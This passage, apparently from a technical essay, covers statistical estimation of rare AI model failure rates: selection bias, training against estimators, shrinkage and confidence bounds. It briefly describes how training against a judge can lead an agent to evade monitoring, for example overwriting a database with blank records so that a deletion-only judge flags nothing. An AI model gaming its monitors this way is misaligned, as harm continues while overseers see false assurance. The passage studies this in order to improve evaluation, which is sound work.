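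The sums cover only failures, so harmless outputs don't affect them. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses this version, which counts only the items of interest. The estimate is too high on average, but by at most $1/n$, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes.

If the 12 failures had instead consisted of six kinds that each appeared twice, the estimate would be zero, and the repairs would probably have removed most of the risk. A *kind* therefore has to mean the set of failures that one repair removes. Grouping failures too broadly makes the estimate too low. The estimate also holds only if the repairs don't cause new failures.

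*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends $s/n$ for deciding when to release software. The estimate is a conservative upper bound, as the paper calls it, only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in just 53% of samples. A general 95% bound from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* allows an error of about five percentage points with 10,000 tests, which is far too wide to be useful here. If the failures come from a very large number of very rare kinds, the Clopper-Pearson interval for 12 failures applies and gives a range of about 0.06% to 0.21% for the rate of unseen kinds.

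The estimate also covers only failures that the test could have produced. *STADS* (2018), which applies such methods to programs that generate random software tests, adds the assumption that the way tests are generated does not change much during testing. In one of its experiments, the test generator learned from its own results. After ten minutes, the tests were forecast to reach 71.7% of the program's code within another five minutes, but they reached 83.3%. A team that uses each failure it finds to look for similar ones breaks the same assumption.

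### Training against an estimator

Training can select for a low estimate much more strongly than choosing among 20 checkpoints can, because it adjusts all of the model's parameters. If the estimate changes smoothly with the parameters, gradient descent can reduce it directly, as ARC proposes.

Wu and Hilton argue that training a model to lower its estimated failure rate generalizes *adversarial training*, which searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them. An importance sampling estimate is a weighted count of the failures found by sampling from the proposal distribution, so lowering the estimate means training on those failures. Activation extrapolation doesn't need examples of failures, so training against it could in principle reduce failures that no search can find.

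Training removes the failures an estimator can detect and leaves the ones it can't. Suppose a model's failure rate is $10^{-4}$ and the estimator's proposal covers 99% of that. The estimate is only 1% too low, which is excellent by the standards of the experiments described earlier. Training then makes the covered failures a thousand times rarer and doesn't affect the others. The true rate is now about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ and the estimate is about $10^{-7}$, eleven times too low. The model is much safer, but testing the estimator before training would not have revealed this error.

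Splitting and automated judges have the same weakness. If training uses a score that rises before most failures, the failures without warning signs will remain. If a judge flags only deletions, an agent may learn to overwrite a database with blank records instead, which would reduce the flag rate to zero without reducing the harm.

Training can also make an extrapolated estimate less accurate. Wu and Hilton's simplest method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. The gap is zero when the model outputs the target and negative otherwise. Suppose the average gap is five standard deviations below zero, but one prompt in a million belongs to a separate group that always produces the target. The normal fit gives an estimate of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, while the true rate is $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$. If training lowers the average gap to six standard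 deviations below zero without affecting the unusual prompts, the estimate falls to $10^{-9}$. The true rate only falls to $10^{-6}$, so the estimate goes from about four times too low to a thousand times too low.

More data of the same kind wouldn't correct such errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a predictive model is accurate on randomly assigned treatments and the analyst uses separate data for choosing and evaluating. Even so, none of the chosen treatment's predicted benefit is real, because optimization moves towards cases where data are sparse and the model is wrong. For language models, fresh rollouts remove the bias that comes from selecting a model partly for its lucky results, but they can't correct a judge that misses the same failures every time.

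### Fresh tests and split samples

The simplest remedy for selection bias is to test the chosen model again on new prompts. In the checkpoint example, 1,000 new tests give an unbiased estimate, but they produce only one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100,000 new tests. In Hu and Tang's loops, comparing the first and last instructions on 64 new questions also removed the average bias, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

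A fresh test works only once, because a developer who discards a checkpoint that fails it and tries another is selecting on test results again. If seven checkpoints passed the first test, there is a 96% chance that at least one will also pass a second test of 1,000 samples.

*Sample splitting* needs no extra tests. The developer uses half of the results to choose a model and the other half to estimate its failure rate, so each step relies on only half the failures. If ten checkpoints have a failure rate of $10^{-3}$ and ten have a rate of $10^{-4}$, choosing with 500 tests per checkpoint instead of 1,000 lowers the chance of picking one of the safer ten from 72% to 62%.

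Hu and Tang tested a similar rule that chose a rewrite on one half of the questions and kept it only if it also did better on the other half. Over whole runs, the rule did no better than keeping whichever rewrite scored best. *Cross-validation* swaps the halves so that every result is used both to choose and to check, but *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* warns that the resulting risk estimate can still be biased.

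### Correcting for the number of candidates

A developer can also keep all the tests and widen the bound. To make a 95% bound hold for all $m$ candidates at once, divide the permitted error of 5% by $m$. For a candidate with no failures in $n$ tests, the upper bound becomes

$$\frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3 + \ln m}{n}.$$

With 20 checkpoints and 1,000 tests of each, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. Getting back to 0.3% would take another 20,000 tests across all the checkpoints, or only 1,000 fresh tests of the chosen one.

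The correction has to count every candidate that the developer could have ended up choosing. If each result influences what the developer builds next, 30 decisions to accept or reject a change can lead to $2^{30}$ different final models, about a billion. The bound is then about $24/n$, eight times the usual $3/n$.

Xu and colleagues correct the estimate itself with a modified bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, find the winner on that set, and measure how far its score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the average excess down to match the full number of tasks. To check the method, they chose the winner on one half of the tasks and measured its true score on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

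This correction works less well for rare failures. In the checkpoint example, with ties broken at random, it raises the typical estimate from zero to about $4.3 \times 10^{-4}$, less than half the true rate. If no checkpoint had any failures, the correction would be zero.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates, which pull each result towards what is typical for such candidates. If failure rates vary between checkpoints according to a gamma distribution with mean $\mu$ and shape $a$, the estimate after $K$ failures in $n$ tests is approximately

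$$\frac{a + K}{a/\mu + n}.$$

This is the same as adding $a$ failures in $a/\mu$ imaginary tests. If the prior is right, choosing the lowest of these estimates causes no bias, because each one is already adjusted for the luck in its own result.

Shrinkage can also change which model the developer chooses. Suppose one checkpoint has no failures in 100 tests and another has one failure in 10,000 tests. The first has the lower naive estimate, but with $\mu = 10^{-3}$ and $a = 1$, the shrunken estimates are $9.1 \times 10^{-4}$ for the first and $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ for the second, so the second is the better choice.

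When there are many candidates, the developer can estimate the prior from their results. The 20 identical checkpoints together have about 20 failures in 20,000 tests. If the counts vary no more than chance would explain, the best estimate for every checkpoint is the shared rate of about $10^{-3}$, with a relative error of 22%. That is much more precise than an estimate from 1,000 fresh tests of the chosen checkpoint. But pooling would hide a checkpoint whose failure rate really was different, and if none of the 20 had failed, the result would depend on the developer's assumptions about $\mu$ and $a$.

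In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinkage was accurate on average but unreliable in individual cases. With 16 questions, it reduced the average error in the winners' measured advantage over the other rewrites from 5.0 points to 0.6. They also used a prior from a pilot to predict how much the first accepted rewrite would overstate its gain. On average, they predicted 9.0 points and found 9.1. But in one setting they predicted 5.9 and found 1.9, and in another they predicted 7.0 and found 12.9.

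### Upper bounds as the target

A developer can choose the model with the lowest upper confidence bound instead of the lowest estimate. This penalizes candidates with few tests. No failures in 100 tests gives a bound of 3%, while one failure in 10,000 gives 0.05%. If every candidate had the same number of tests, the ranking is the same as with the estimate. The bound still needs a correction for the number of candidates.

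The equivalent for training is to minimize the worst risk over all distributions close to the observed sample. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) studies objectives of this kind, which limit the probability that the final estimate is too optimistic. Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda (2013), in *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization*, apply a similar idea to CVaR because its estimate depends on a small part of the sample. A larger margin gives more protection but can make the model needlessly cautious. The margin covers only distributions near the sample, so it doesn't protect against a kind of failure that the sample contains no evidence of.

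### Refitting the proposal

A proposal fitted before training concentrates on failures that training then removes. Refitting it after each round lets the search target the failures that remain. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes databases and leaks passwords, the first proposal almost never produced leaks. Once training has removed the deletions, leaks may be the easiest failures to find, and the next round can train on them. If the search still doesn't find leaks, the estimate will be close to zero and training will appear to have finished.

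Refitting also takes more computation as training succeeds, because the cross-entropy method uses only the failures in its trial draws, and each round leaves fewer of them. If each refit took as long as training Yang and colleagues' proposals for short GPT-2 outputs, 20 rounds would take as long as almost a million ordinary rollouts.

Wu and Hilton note that adversarial training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. A developer can therefore check the estimate by training against one method and estimating the final failure rate with another. If the second method finds many failures, the first method's estimate was too low, but if it finds none, both methods may have missed the same kind of failure. Ordinary rollouts of the final model avoid this problem if a reliable judge checks them, but measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate this way takes millions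 of rollouts.
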